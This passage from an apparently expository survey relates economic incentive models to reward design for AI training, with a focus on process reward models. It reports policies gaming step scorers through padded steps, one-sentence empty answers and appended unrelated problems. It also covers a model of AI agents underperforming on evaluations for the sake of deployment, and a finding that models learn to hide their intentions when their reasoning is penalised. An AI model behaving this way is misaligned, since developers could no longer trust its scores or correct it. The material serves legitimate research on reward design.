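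| rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Training with the usual rubric made the model cover more of the wanted content, but its answers became nearly four times as long, and the evaluator almost always preferred the original. Adding two criteria, that every part be necessary and that every claim be correct, barely helped. The medical rubrics average about 30 criteria, so with equal weights, passing both new ones would add only about 0.06 to the reward. In FORK, doubling an answer's precision from 0.26 to 0.52 at a recall of 0.36 raises its reward from 0.30 to 0.43. As in the multitask model, both the content the reward covers and the weight it gives each part matter.

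How the two measures are combined also matters. A plain average of precision and recall let the model make up for missing content with short, safe answers, and recall fell to 26.2%. On the science benchmark, FORK with $\beta = 1.25$ won 67.1% of comparisons, compared with 16.1% for the usual rubric, though its recall was lower (58.9% against 64.4%).

FORK's weak point is judging which sentences are necessary. The model that graded answers during training agreed only moderately with stronger models on this, with a correlation of 0.53. Sharing out credit was meant to improve on simply asking the grader, and in the main medical evaluation it did, with a win rate of 68.0% against 44.0%. But when Ryu and colleagues gave the evaluator different instructions, the two versions won 84.8% and 84.6%. Both results support adding a precision term, but the advantage of measuring it by sharing out credit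 depends on the evaluator's instructions.

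## Agents paid according to what the evaluator believes about them

In the models so far, the designer commits to a rule for turning scores into reward. Many rewards depend instead on what the evaluator believes about the agent. A manager promotes the employee who seems most able, and a company gives a coding agent access to more customers if it expects the agent to serve them well. Scores matter here because they change the evaluator's opinion, and the evaluator then does whatever seems best, without having promised a reward for any particular score. Such an evaluator uses everything the scores reveal, so the argument that a designer can always garble a sharper signal back into a less sharp one no longer applies.

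### Working to look able

Holmström's model of career concerns, which circulated from 1982 and appeared in 1999, is the standard treatment of such rewards. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, derives a version with a single round of work. A worker's output is

$$X = \theta + a + \varepsilon,$$

where $\theta$ is ability (not the policy parameters that share the letter), $a$ is effort and $\varepsilon$ is luck. Ability has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_\theta^2$, and luck has mean zero and variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Neither side knows $\theta$. Effort costs the worker $a^2/2$, and the manager, who sees only $X$, pays whatever ability the worker seems to have.

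A manager who expects effort $a^*$ subtracts it from the output and takes a weighted average of the remainder and the prior mean:

$$E[\theta \mid X] = w\,(X - a^*) + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

One more unit of effort raises $X$ by one unit and pay by $w$. The worker therefore adds effort until its marginal cost, $a$, equals $w$. The manager can work this out and expects that effort, so pay averages $\mu$, as it would if nobody made any effort. The worker still has to make the effort, because doing less than expected would make them look less able.

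With a prior variance of 1, the marginal reward for effort is 0.5 when luck has variance 1 and 0.8 when it has variance 0.25. More precise information about output therefore strengthens the incentive. In two variants that Liang sets as exercises, the manager also sees a second signal. If that signal is ability plus noise of variance 1, the manager gives a weight of one third to each of three equally precise sources (the prior, the output and the new signal), and the marginal reward falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If the second signal is instead about luck, such as how hard the task turned out to be, it removes half the variance of luck and the marginal reward rises to 0.67.

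The last two columns below give the surplus (the value of the effort minus its cost), assuming a unit of useful effort is worth 1 and a unit of gaming is worth nothing.

| What the manager sees | Marginal reward | Surplus if effort is useful | Surplus if effort is gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| output, luck variance 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| output, luck variance 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.480 | −0.320 |
| output, luck variance 1, and a signal of ability | 0.33 | 0.278 | −0.056 |
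| output, luck variance 1, and a signal of luck | 0.67 | 0.444 | −0.222 |

The marginal reward is the same in both cases because $w$ depends only on how much the manager learns about ability from output. An hour of writing special cases for the tests earns as much as an hour of repairs if it raises the test results by the same amount. A designer who suspects most effort goes into gaming would therefore prefer the third row to the second.

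A signal of ability strengthens incentives when the employer can commit to a contract. Unknown ability makes output a noisier measure of effort, and the signal removes some of that noise. In the example, it lowers the variance of the noise from 2 to 1.5. With risk aversion and the slope of marginal cost both equal to 1, the best bonus rate under Holmström's formula for linear contracts then rises from 0.33 to 0.40. If pay instead follows the manager's opinion of the worker, the same signal weakens the incentive, because a manager who already knows the worker's ability learns little from the output.

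Other workers' results can help a manager judge a worker's ability or luck. Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, studies how to rate several workers whose abilities are related. Take two workers with prior and luck variances of 1. If their abilities have a correlation of 0.5 and their luck is independent, a manager who sees both outputs gives each worker's own output a weight of 0.47 instead of 0.5. A colleague's success suggests that both are able, which leaves less to learn from the worker's own result. If instead their luck has that correlation and their abilities are independent, the weight rises to 0.53, because the colleague's result helps to show whether conditions were good. Yildirim finds that when each employer sees only its own worker's rating, the best rating rewards a worker for a colleague's success if the worker's own output is very noisy and penalises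 the worker for it if that output is precise.

### When a blurred report gets more effort

The results in the table assume normal distributions and that effort and ability add together. Without these assumptions, more precision need not strengthen the incentive, as examples by Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole show. In *Information Design and Career Concerns*, Rodina (2017) describes their argument as a local one that holds the market's expectation about effort fixed. Rodina then works out what happens when that expectation adjusts.

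In Rodina's example, a worker can succeed or fail. The third column below shows how much more able the worker looks after a success than after a failure. This gap depends on how much effort the market thinks the worker made.

| Effort | Chance of success | Gain in perceived ability from success | Cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| moderate | 1/2 | 2 | 0.17 |
| high | 2/3 | 1 | 0.50 |

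If the market expects moderate effort, success is worth 2, and high effort pays slightly better than moderate effort (0.833 against 0.830). If the market expects high effort, success is worth only 1, and no effort pays best. When the market sees every result, the worker will do what the market expects only if it expects no effort.

Now let the employer report one success in seven as a failure, at random. A reported failure looks less damning, and success is worth 1.5 on average. Moderate effort then earns 0.58, while either alternative earns 0.50, so the market can correctly expect it. (Rodina's text has the employer hide half of the successes. By the same calculation, this would cut the value of success to 0.67, which is too little to make moderate effort worthwhile.)

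Blurring helps here because high effort makes the result less informative about ability than moderate effort does. Rodina proves that full disclosure gets the most effort if three conditions hold: effort makes better results more likely, better results indicate higher ability, and effort makes results more informative about ability. The third condition depends on the task. If only an able person working hard can solve a problem, effort makes the result more informative. On a routine task that anyone can complete with care, the market learns about ability only when the worker is careless, so an evaluator who reports every result may get less effort than one who blurs them.

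Saeedi and Shourideh (2026), in *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, ask which results should get the same rating. An intermediary, such as an online marketplace, sees results that are a noisy indicator of the agent's work and publishes a rating, and buyers pay what they expect the work to be worth. If a higher result is always stronger evidence of effort, as economists usually assume (the likelihood ratio rises with the result), full disclosure gets the most effort. If effort makes both very good and very bad results more likely, the bad results should all get the same rating.

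Consider repairs that are worth 0, 5 or 10 to buyers. A routine repair is worth 5 with probability 0.8, and 0 or 10 with probability 0.1 each. An ambitious repair is worth 5 with probability 0.6, and 0 or 10 with probability 0.2 each. Under full disclosure both earn 5 on average, so the agent gains nothing by choosing ambitious work. Suppose instead that the intermediary gives 0 and 5 the same grade, and buyers expect ambitious work. They pay 3.75 for the merged grade and 10 for the top one, so switching from routine to ambitious work raises the agent's average payment from 4.375 to 5. An intermediary that wants to encourage routine work should instead merge 5 and 10. Buyers who expect routine work then pay about 5.56 for the merged grade, and switching from ambitious to routine work raises the agent's average payment from 4.44 to 5.

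Saeedi and Shourideh also allow for window dressing, which raises the indicator without raising the value of the work. In that case it can be best to merge results at one end, even if effort affects them in the regular way. Which end depends on where the indicator is more informative about window dressing than about real work. The best rating in their model never adds random noise, though they consider only ratings that never rank a lower result above a higher one.

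### The pitfall of precision

Workers in the career-concerns model don't know their own ability. By contrast, a developer who submits a coding agent for approval usually has some idea how good the agent is, and the evaluator wants to find out. Si and Zhou (2026) show in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* that a more precise test can make such an evaluator worse off.

Each applicant has a quality $\theta$, called a type, that only the applicant knows. The applicant chooses an effort $e$ at a cost of $e/\theta$, so effort comes cheaper to better applicants. It does nothing except raise the test score, like tuning a coding agent to the approval test. The evaluator sees

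$$s = e + \varepsilon/\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the precision of the test, and then approves or rejects. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant. To the evaluator it is worth $v(\theta)$, which is positive for suitable applicants and negative for the others. Without a test, the evaluator would reject everyone.

If the test is precise enough, there is an equilibrium in which the evaluator approves scores above some standard. Applicants above a certain type make enough effort to aim above it, and all others make none. There is always a second equilibrium, in which nobody makes an effort and the evaluator rejects everyone. In the first equilibrium, a more precise test makes applicants who make no effort less likely to pass by luck, and those who make an effort less likely to fail by bad luck. Effort also leads to approval more reliably, so some unsuitable applicants who used to give up start making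 an effort.

Si and Zhou prove that the evaluator's payoff rises with precision when the test is barely precise enough for this equilibrium and falls with precision when the test is already very precise. At high precision, lucky passes and unlucky failures are rare, so the first two effects are small. But each additional unsuitable applicant who makes the effort goes from almost certain rejection to almost certain approval.

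In Si and Zhou's main example, types are spread evenly between 5 and 15, and approving an agent of type $\theta$ is worth $\theta - 11$ to the evaluator. Si and Zhou plot the payoff but don't list its values. The figures below follow from their equilibrium conditions when the noise $\varepsilon$ has density $\tfrac12 e^{-|\varepsilon|}$, one of the two kinds they plot. The last column shows the payoff when the evaluator announces the best possible standard in advance and keeps to it.

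| Precision $\rho$ | Lowest type that makes an effort | Evaluator's payoff | Payoff with a standard fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 11.0 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 0.37 | 10.0 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.47 | 9.0 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 0.79 | 8.0 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| almost no noise | 7.8 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

When the test has almost no noise, the evaluator approves 72% of applicants, nearly half of whom are unsuitable. The evaluator would do better with the noisiest test in the table.

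The problem is that the evaluator will want to lower the standard after seeing the scores. If the standard is 11 and the test is very precise, only suitable applicants find it worthwhile to aim for 11. A score just below 11 therefore almost certainly comes from a suitable applicant who had slightly bad luck, and the evaluator will want to approve that applicant. Applicants foresee this, and the lower standard attracts weaker applicants. The standard stops falling only when approving applicants who score exactly at it brings the evaluator, on average, neither gain nor loss.

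An evaluator who can commit to a standard sets it so high that only suitable applicants try to meet it. The evaluator then rejects some applicants who are probably suitable, especially when the test is noisy. A more precise test always helps in this case, because any extra applicants it attracts are suitable. Competition can have a similar effect. If two applicants compete for one place, the evaluator takes the one with the higher score and has no standard to lower.

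Committing to a less precise test is the weaker remedy, and it works only if applicants can see how precise the test is. If the evaluator chooses the precision in private, the most precise test is the best choice however applicants behave. Applicants expect this and prepare accordingly, so the evaluator ends up with the result at the bottom of the third column.

Si and Zhou contrast this with a reward that rises smoothly with reputation. Types now have a normal distribution with variance $\omega^2$, and each applicant maximises $E[\theta \mid s] - \tfrac12(e-\theta)^2$. Every type then chooses

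$$e = \theta + k, \qquad k = \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2 + 1/\rho^2}.$$

If $\omega^2$ is 1, raising $\rho$ from 1 to 2 raises $k$ from 0.5 to 0.8, the same numbers as in the career-concerns model. Greater precision inflates scores here too, but by the same amount for all applicants, so the evaluator subtracts $k$ and knows more than before. In the approval model, only some unsuitable applicants start to inflate their scores, which makes them hard to tell apart from suitable ones. Si and Zhou found the same rise and fall in simulations in which the cost of effort grows with its square and in which applicants can choose only between full effort and none. They conjecture that other rewards that come in steps, such as grades or tiers of access, also lead to the pitfall.

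### Giving the data less weight than it deserves

An evaluator can also lose information under a smooth reward if some agents game more than others. In Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, an agent's natural score is $\eta$, which is what the designer wants to know. The designer sees $x$ and gives the agent an allocation $y$, such as a credit limit or a place in search results:

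$$x = \eta + \beta\gamma, \qquad y = \beta x + \beta_0.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the agent's ability to game, with a constant from the original formula included in it. Agents game in proportion to $\beta$, the weight the designer puts on the score. The designer wants $y$ as close as possible to $\eta$.

A naive designer collects data before the score has any consequences, finds that $x$ equals $\eta$, and sets $\beta = 1$. Agents respond by gaming, and the score predicts $\eta$ less well. The designer then fits the rule again to the new data. If $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are uncorrelated with variances $\sigma_\eta^2$ and $\sigma_\gamma^2$, the regression gives a new weight of

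$$\frac{\sigma_\eta^2}{\sigma_\eta^2 + \beta^2\sigma_\gamma^2}.$$

Frankel and Kartik illustrate the process with a weight that settles at 0.7. With $\sigma_\eta^2 = 1$, this happens when $\sigma_\gamma^2$ is about 0.87. The weight starts at 1, moves to 0.53, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.74, and gradually approaches 0.7. At that point the rule fits the data it produces, and the designer has no reason to change it.

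A weight below 0.7 would still be better. The average squared error is $(1-\beta)^2 + 0.87\beta^4$, which is 0.87 for the naive weight, 0.30 at 0.7 and 0.27 at the best weight, about 0.61. Because 0.7 fits the existing data best, a slightly lower weight barely increases the error on those data, but it reduces gaming and so improves the data collected afterwards. The designer has to keep the weight at 0.61 even though a regression on the new data would give about 0.76.

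This under-weighting works for a designer who can commit to a decision rule. A designer who can commit only to the test can build the restraint into the test. As Si and Zhou describe it, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) let an applicant falsify a test's inputs at a cost, and find that the best test is deliberately random to deter weak applicants from falsifying. In Ball's model (2025), an intermediary observes several features that agents can manipulate and combines them into one score. The decision-maker makes no commitment to under-weight the score and uses it as well as possible, yet still does better than when seeing all the features. Combining the features discourages manipulation because it hides details that the decision-maker would otherwise be unable to ignore.

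Under-weighting and deliberate noise both reduce gaming but give up some accuracy on existing behaviour. If everybody gamed equally, $\sigma_\gamma^2$ would be zero, the regression would give a weight of 1 at every round, and under-weighting the score or adding noise would only make the decisions worse. Frankel and Kartik also assume that gaming affects the designer only by destroying information. If effort in response to the score is partly useful, as studying for an exam may be, a lower weight has the further drawback of discouraging it.

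### When a high score brings restrictions

So far, the agent has wanted to look better than it is. If the evaluator restricts agents that seem too capable, the agent may want to look worse. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, includes a small model of this case. An AI agent has a capability $\eta$ and chooses its performance $a$ in an evaluation, anywhere from zero up to $\eta$. Falling short of full performance costs it $\tfrac12(\eta - a)^2$. The evaluation measures $a$ perfectly, and with probability $\omega$ the score becomes available to whoever decides on deployment. An agent with a known score of $a$ is deployed with probability $d_0 - \nu a$, and an agent whose score stays hidden with probability $d_0$. The agent values deployment at $B$ and discounts the future by a factor $\delta$. Its best performance is

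$$a^* = \max\{\eta - \delta B \omega\nu,\ 0\}.$$

With $\eta = 1$, $\delta B = 0.8$ and $\nu = 0.5$, an agent whose score never counts performs at 1. Performance falls to 0.8 if the score counts half the time, and to 0.6 if it always counts. The evaluation is perfectly accurate in all three cases, which differ only in how often the score counts. For any fixed behaviour, a larger $\omega$ gives the decision-maker more information in Blackwell's sense.

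Tian's result is theoretical. It follows from assuming that $B$ is positive, and Tian offers no data on whether AI systems value deployment or hold back for its sake. If every agent had the same $B$, the decision-maker could recover the true capability by adding $\delta B\omega\nu$ to each positive score. This correction fails if agents differ in how much they value deployment, because an agent with low capability could then get the same score as a more capable one that strongly values deployment. Differences in gaming ability cause the same problem in Frankel and Kartik's model.

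Commitment alone does not help here, because the deployment rule in Tian's model is already fixed in advance. The designer would have to change the rule so that it penalizes the agent less for a higher score. That may conflict with the purpose of the evaluation if the designer wants to restrict capable agents because they could do more damage.

### What carries over to training

During a training run, the reward rule is usually fixed, and reputation isn't one of the policy's goals. The career-concerns incentive can still arise if the evaluator's score is an estimate of how good the agent is. A manager's expectation about effort shifts all scores by the same constant, which the baseline cancels, leaving the weight $w$ on the agent's output as the incentive. A policy trained in small steps to maximise this score minus the cost of its effort would reach the same effort as Holmström's worker,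 without any notion of a career.

The size of $w$ matters less in training than in employment. Under GRPO, prior information about the policy's ability affects every attempt in a group equally. It also lowers $w$, but dividing by the spread of the scores cancels that reduction unless the evaluator adds random errors after forming its estimate. Telling a judge which model wrote the answers would therefore do little to weaken the incentive for good work or for gaming within a group.

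Frankel and Kartik's cycle of fitting and gaming is the closest match to practice, because designers revise graders and thresholds between rounds of training. A company might train a reward model on existing repairs, train the agent against it, find that the agent writes long explanations to get higher scores, and fit the reward model again to the new repairs. Each refitted reward model is fitted to how well explanations predicted quality when the agent was trained against the previous model. The weight that explanations end up with need not be the best one for training.

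The remedy is to give easily manipulated features less weight than the latest data suggest. Under GRPO, only their weight relative to the rest of the reward matters. The designer does not have to persuade the policy that the restraint will last, as an employer would, because the policy responds to rewards it has already received. The designer only has to avoid raising the weight again when the data look cleaner. Frankel and Kartik did not study AI training, and their formula assumes that gaming grows in proportion to the weight. That assumption would fail for a policy that can game with no downside, and even a small weight might then lead to a lot of gaming.

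The pitfall of precision depends on applicants being able to compare a large effort with none. A policy that changes only in small steps may never reach the large effort. In the row with a precision of 0.79, the first unit of effort raises the chance of approval by only about 0.006 and subtracts 0.067 from even the best applicant's payoff. A learner that followed this slope would stay at zero. It could still learn to make a large effort if some of its varied attempts happened to meet the standard, or if it could reason about the test. The model also requires a mixture of types, while a training run usually has a single policy. The model therefore fits training less well than it fits the approval of finished agents, where developers know their own product and decide how much to tune it to the test.

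The basic update alone would not produce the underperformance Tian describes, because a policy earns no reward during training for being deployed later. A policy that had come to value deployment could deliberately underperform if it knew how the developer would use the score. Selection between rounds could have a similar effect even if no policy valued deployment. If a developer trained several versions, set aside those that scored too high on a test of dangerous skills, and continued training from the rest, the remaining versions would include some that are less capable and some that only do badly on that test.

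## Scoring the steps or scoring the result

An evaluator can judge an agent by its actions or by their consequences. For example, a reviewer can read the agent's patch before any customer uses it, or a company can count the wrong invoices afterwards. *The Wrong Kind of Information* (Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider, 2022) summarises the economist Andrea Prat's 2005 conclusion that more precise information about consequences is beneficial, while more precise information about actions is harmful.

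### Judging the choice before the result

Suppose half of the contractors who might repair the invoicing program are able and half are weak, and none of them knows which kind they are. The bug is in the discount module with probability 0.6 and in the database code with probability 0.4. Each contractor has a private hunch about where it is. An able contractor's hunch is always right, and a weak contractor's is right half the time. All of them want the company to think they are able.

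If the company judges the contractors by whether the repair works, they follow their hunches. Able contractors then always succeed and weak ones succeed half the time. A working repair raises the probability that the contractor is able from 1/2 to 2/3, and a failed one lowers it to zero. A hunch that points to the database code is right two times in three, so it is worth following. Overall, 75% of the repairs work.

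Now suppose the company judges contractors by which file they edited, before it knows whether the repair works. If all contractors followed their hunches, able ones would edit the discount module 60% of the time and weak ones 50% of the time. The company would then put the probability of being able at 0.55 for a contractor who edited the discount module and 0.44 for one who edited the database code. Contractors whose hunch favours the database code would therefore edit the discount module anyway. Once everyone does so, only 60% of the repairs work, and the company can no longer tell who is able.

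The loss in this example arises because the company judges the choice without seeing the result. If it saw both, it would think equally well of a successful repair in either place, and contractors would go back to following their hunches. A grader that scores an agent's steps by how much they resemble competent work can cause the same loss in a trained policy. If most good repairs start in the discount module, starting there raises the score even when something in the code suggests the fault is elsewhere.

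### When better evidence leads to worse decisions

Kuvalekar and colleagues study an evaluator who sees the choice, the result and part of the evidence behind the choice. In their model, an agent chooses between a risky project and a safe alternative, using two signals about whether the project will succeed. A court can later check one signal but not the other. If the project fails, the court looks at the checkable signal, forms an opinion about whether the agent was biased towards risky projects, and sets a punishment up to a limit that a designer chose in advance. They prove that a more precise uncheckable signal always leads to more efficient decisions, but a more precise checkable signal can lead to less efficient ones.

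Suppose a contractor can either rewrite the invoicing module or make a small, safe patch. Half of all rewrites would work. A rewrite is worth 1 to the company if it works and −1 if it fails, and the patch is worth 0. An automated report predicts whether the rewrite will work. The contractor also reads the code and makes a separate prediction, which nobody else can check. Half the contractors want what the company wants. The other half enjoy rewriting and gain 1 from every rewrite, whether or not it works. For simplicity, the company charges the same fine for any failed rewrite.

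The fine should be large enough that contractors who enjoy rewriting don't go ahead when their own reading is unfavourable, but small enough that other contractors still go ahead when their own reading is favourable and the report is unfavourable.

| Report is right | Own reading is right | Smallest fine that stops bad rewrites | Largest fine that allows good ones | Company's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
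| 60% | 80% | 1.38 | 1.67 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 80% | 1.58 | 0.71 | 0.275 |
| 70% | 90% | 1.26 | 2.86 | 0.40 |

With the weaker report, a fine of 1.5 gets every contractor to do what is best for the company, but no fine achieves this with the better report. Failure is more likely after an unfavourable result from the better report than from the weaker one, so well-meaning contractors find the rewrite less attractive and are more likely to have to pay the fine. They go ahead only if the fine is below 0.71, which is too low to deter the others. The company does best with a fine of about 2, at which well-meaning contractors never go against the report. Only contractors who enjoy rewriting then still make worthwhile rewrites against its advice.

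Improving the contractor's own reading instead, as in the last row, solves the problem. A report good enough to replace that reading would also solve it. If the report were right 90% of the time and the contractor 80%, the company could fine the contractor only for failures that the report had warned against, and the company's payoff would be 0.40.

For a coding agent, the checkable evidence is what it writes down and what the logs record, but it may also have learned patterns that it cannot put into words. A grader that marks down every step without a written justification could train the agent to stop using those patterns, and a grader better at detecting missing justifications would make this effect stronger. This is only an analogy, because the formal result depends on a mixture of biased and unbiased agents. A company with no biased contractors to deter could drop the fine.

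### What rewards can achieve with each kind of measurement

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) sets out what a designer can do with different measurements when there is no limit on rewards. The action is what the agent does, and the state is the fact about the world that determines which action is right, such as where the bug is.

| | State not measured | State measured coarsely | State measured exactly |
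|---|---|---|---|
| **Action not measured** | Rewards achieve nothing | Rewards can draw out the agent's beliefs, as far as the rough measure separates them | Rewards can draw out the agent's beliefs about the state, but not its preferences or abilities |
| **Action measured coarsely** | Rewards separate only the actions that the measure separates | Rewards respond to rough measures of both | Rewards for each rough class of action can vary with the state |
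| **Action measured exactly** | Each action can have its own reward, but the same one in every state | Each action can have its own reward, which varies with a rough measure of the state | Every combination of action and state can have its own reward, and the designer gets the best possible outcome |

An evaluator who watches every step but doesn't know what the problem calls for is in the bottom-left cell. Watching the steps can be enough if the agent already wants roughly the right thing. In many of their examples, the designer wants the action $a$ to match the state $\theta$, while the agent prefers to overshoot by $b$ and has the payoff $-(a-\theta-b)^2$. A designer who knows $b$ can add the reward $-2ba$. The agent's best choice is then $a = \theta$, even though the designer never learns $\theta$.

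This works because the agent's own preference makes it match its action to the state. The reward alone would not produce this match, because a given action would get the same reward in every state.

### Where step scores come from

An outcome reward model scores a language model's complete written solution to a problem, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step, given the question and the steps before it.

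Two early papers compared the approaches on mathematics. Uesato and colleagues (2022) gave models feedback either on the final answer or on each step of school word problems. Both kinds of feedback led to similar shares of right answers, but with feedback on steps, fewer of those answers came from faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on outcomes and another on human labels for individual steps, then used each to pick the best of many solutions to harder problems. The reward model trained on steps picked correct solutions more often. The study did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions.

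Since then, many designers have replaced human labels with automatic ones, and some PRMs write an explanation before they score a step. Designers also use step scores as rewards in training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRMs are often better than outcome models at picking among finished solutions, but that their advantage in training is less clear and rewards for the result sometimes work better.

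The meaning of a step score depends on how the designer labelled the steps. Lightman and colleagues' dataset has about 800,000 human labels for 12,000 problems, or about 67 per problem. A cheaper method is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step gets 0.75. This label measures the chance of success rather than whether the step is correct. A wrong step gets a high label if the model usually corrects the mistake later, and a correct step gets a low label if the model usually fails on the rest of the problem. In their survey of reinforcement learning for language models, Yang and colleagues cite a finding that such labels are often worse than human ones.

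*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) labels the steps of a solution without using the right answers. A 32-billion-parameter model checks each step 16 times, and the majority decides whether the step is labelled correct. Rahman and colleagues also labelled 788 steps by hand. The majority matched their labels on 89% of the steps, while a single check matched on 76%. If the 16 checks had made independent errors, the majority would have matched on about 99%. The checks must therefore often have shared the same mistake, and repeating them more times would not remove it.

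A PRM trained on these labels scored 67.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. A PRM trained on labels from a checker that was given the right answer scored slightly lower, at 66.4, though one might have expected it to do clearly better. Rahman and colleagues explain that a checker with the answer tends to accept flawed steps that lead to it and reject sound steps in solutions that miss it.

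### Turning step scores into a reward

Designers usually combine the step scores into a reward for the whole solution, except in methods that reward progress, measured as a change in state, or that approve single steps without later reward. The obvious way to combine the scores is to add them. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to each sound step, 0.2 to a wrong step, and 1.0 to an opening remark with no mathematical content.

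| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| four sound steps | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| the same four steps, each stated twice | 7.2 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| one wrong step and seven sound but useless ones | 6.5 | 0.81 | 0.2 |
| only an opening remark | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, repeating every step doubles it, and the padded wrong solution scores higher than the short correct one. The average gives the wrong solution a lower score than the correct ones, but further padding would bring that score closer to 0.9. An extra step can never raise the minimum, so padding cannot increase the reward or hide an error. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes PURE, a 2025 method by Cheng and colleagues that uses the minimum because adding up step scores encourages gaming.

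The last row shows a different weakness of the minimum. A remark that makes no claims contains no errors, so it scores higher than a real solution. The minimum also discourages long solutions, even when the problem needs one. If each honest step has a 5% chance of getting a low score, a ten-step solution avoids low scores only about 60% of the time.

Rahman and colleagues tried two formulas that adjust for the number of steps, and their 7-billion-parameter policy learned to game both. In the first, the PRM's verdict on the whole solution made up 60% of the reward, and the share of steps marked correct made up the other 40%. The policy began splitting simple arithmetic into many small steps. A problem that took it 19 steps early in training later took 39. If one step is wrong in each version, the share of correct steps rises from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds about 0.01 to the reward. Under GRPO,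 even this small difference can produce large credits when all attempts get the same verdict.

The second formula, which Rahman and colleagues took from earlier work, had the opposite effect. A step in a solution with $K$ steps gets a reward of $c/K$, where $c$ is +1 if the PRM marks it correct and −1 if not. The credit for step $k$ is then

$$A_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K} \frac{c_j/K - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all steps in the group of attempts. Suppose a group consists of two correct solutions, one with nine steps and one with a single step. The nine steps earn 1/9 each and the single step earns 1, so $\mu$ is 0.2 and $\sigma$ is 0.27. After normalisation, each of the nine steps counts as −1/3 and the single step as +3. The first step of the long solution therefore gets a credit of −3, even though every step in it is correct.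 The policy learned to put entire solutions into one step.

### Training on step scores alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when step scores are the only reward. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. They ran the experiment with two public PRMs. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success at each step, and the reward was its score for the last step. The Qwen PRM looks for the first error, and the reward was its lowest step score.

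With the Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step. This failure is in the last row of the table above. Taking the minimum removed the reward for padding, but an empty answer was still safer than an attempt.

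To measure how much of the Skywork reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so by this measure style accounts for 43% of the gain. The other 57% remained after the rewording, but accuracy on the training problems stayed so low that this remainder can hardly reflect much better mathematics.

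Tests on existing solutions had given little warning of this. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions, the scores from the Qwen PRM and a larger Skywork model changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. Style seemed to have little effect on the scores until training produced a style that the scorers rewarded. The tests did reveal another weakness, which was that the scores depended little on the question. When the researchers deleted it, the average score fell by just 0.07 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. A scorer that gives a step much the same reward whatever the problem requires is close to the bottom-left cell of Bergemann and colleagues' grid. Qwen's score did change sharply, by 0.85, when the numbers in the question no longer matched those in the solution.

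The experiment is a harsh test of step rewards. The policy was small and the problems were far too hard for it. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3 to 4% means it solved about one. The smaller Skywork model is also a weak scorer, with 36.4 on ProcessBench in Rahman and colleagues' comparison. Tiwari and colleagues did not train the same policy with rewards for right answers, and it found so few that such training might have taught it very little. Their results show that step scores can rise almost to their maximum while the policy learns nothing useful, but not how often this would happen with a better scorer and easier problems.

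Rahman and colleagues found that a policy could also cause a scorer to judge the wrong problem. In these runs, the reward was a single verdict on the whole solution. The policy attempted the assigned problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. The scorer judged the appended problem and gave full reward, while accuracy on the assigned problems fell almost to zero. The researchers prevented this by giving no reward unless the solution contained exactly one answer with nothing after it.

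Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it keeps gaming the task, as Bergemann and colleagues note, citing a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues.

### Letting the result decide which steps count

Step scores are safer if the result determines whether a solution earns credit and the steps determine only where that credit goes. Rahman and colleagues' best-performing method, Selective Advantage, works roughly this way. It gives each solution a credit based on the verdict on the whole solution, then applies positive credit only to steps marked correct and negative credit only to steps marked incorrect. The policy therefore doesn't learn to avoid the good steps in a failed solution or to repeat a harmless mistake in a successful one.

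This method reached an average accuracy of 44.0% on three sets of mathematics problems, compared with 41.1% when every step received the credit for the whole solution. Two of the sets were the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and one more solved problem in either raises the average by about 1.1 points, so the gain could come from very few problems.

The PRM's own verdict, not a known answer, controlled the credit. Without a penalty on the number of steps, the policy wrote longer and longer solutions in which the PRM found few errors. If the PRM marks no step of a failed solution as incorrect, the formula gives that solution no negative credit.

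A known answer allows a stronger check on step rewards. Zheng and colleagues describe PROF, a 2025 method that discards solutions whose step scores conflict with the result. It ranks right and wrong solutions separately so that both remain in the training data. An even simpler rule is to reward a solution with its lowest step score if the final answer is right, and with zero otherwise. The opening remark in the earlier example would then get no reward because it gives no answer, and neither would a fluent wrong solution. Using the lowest score also prevents rewards for padding, whereas using the sum would double the reward for a correct solution if every step were repeated.

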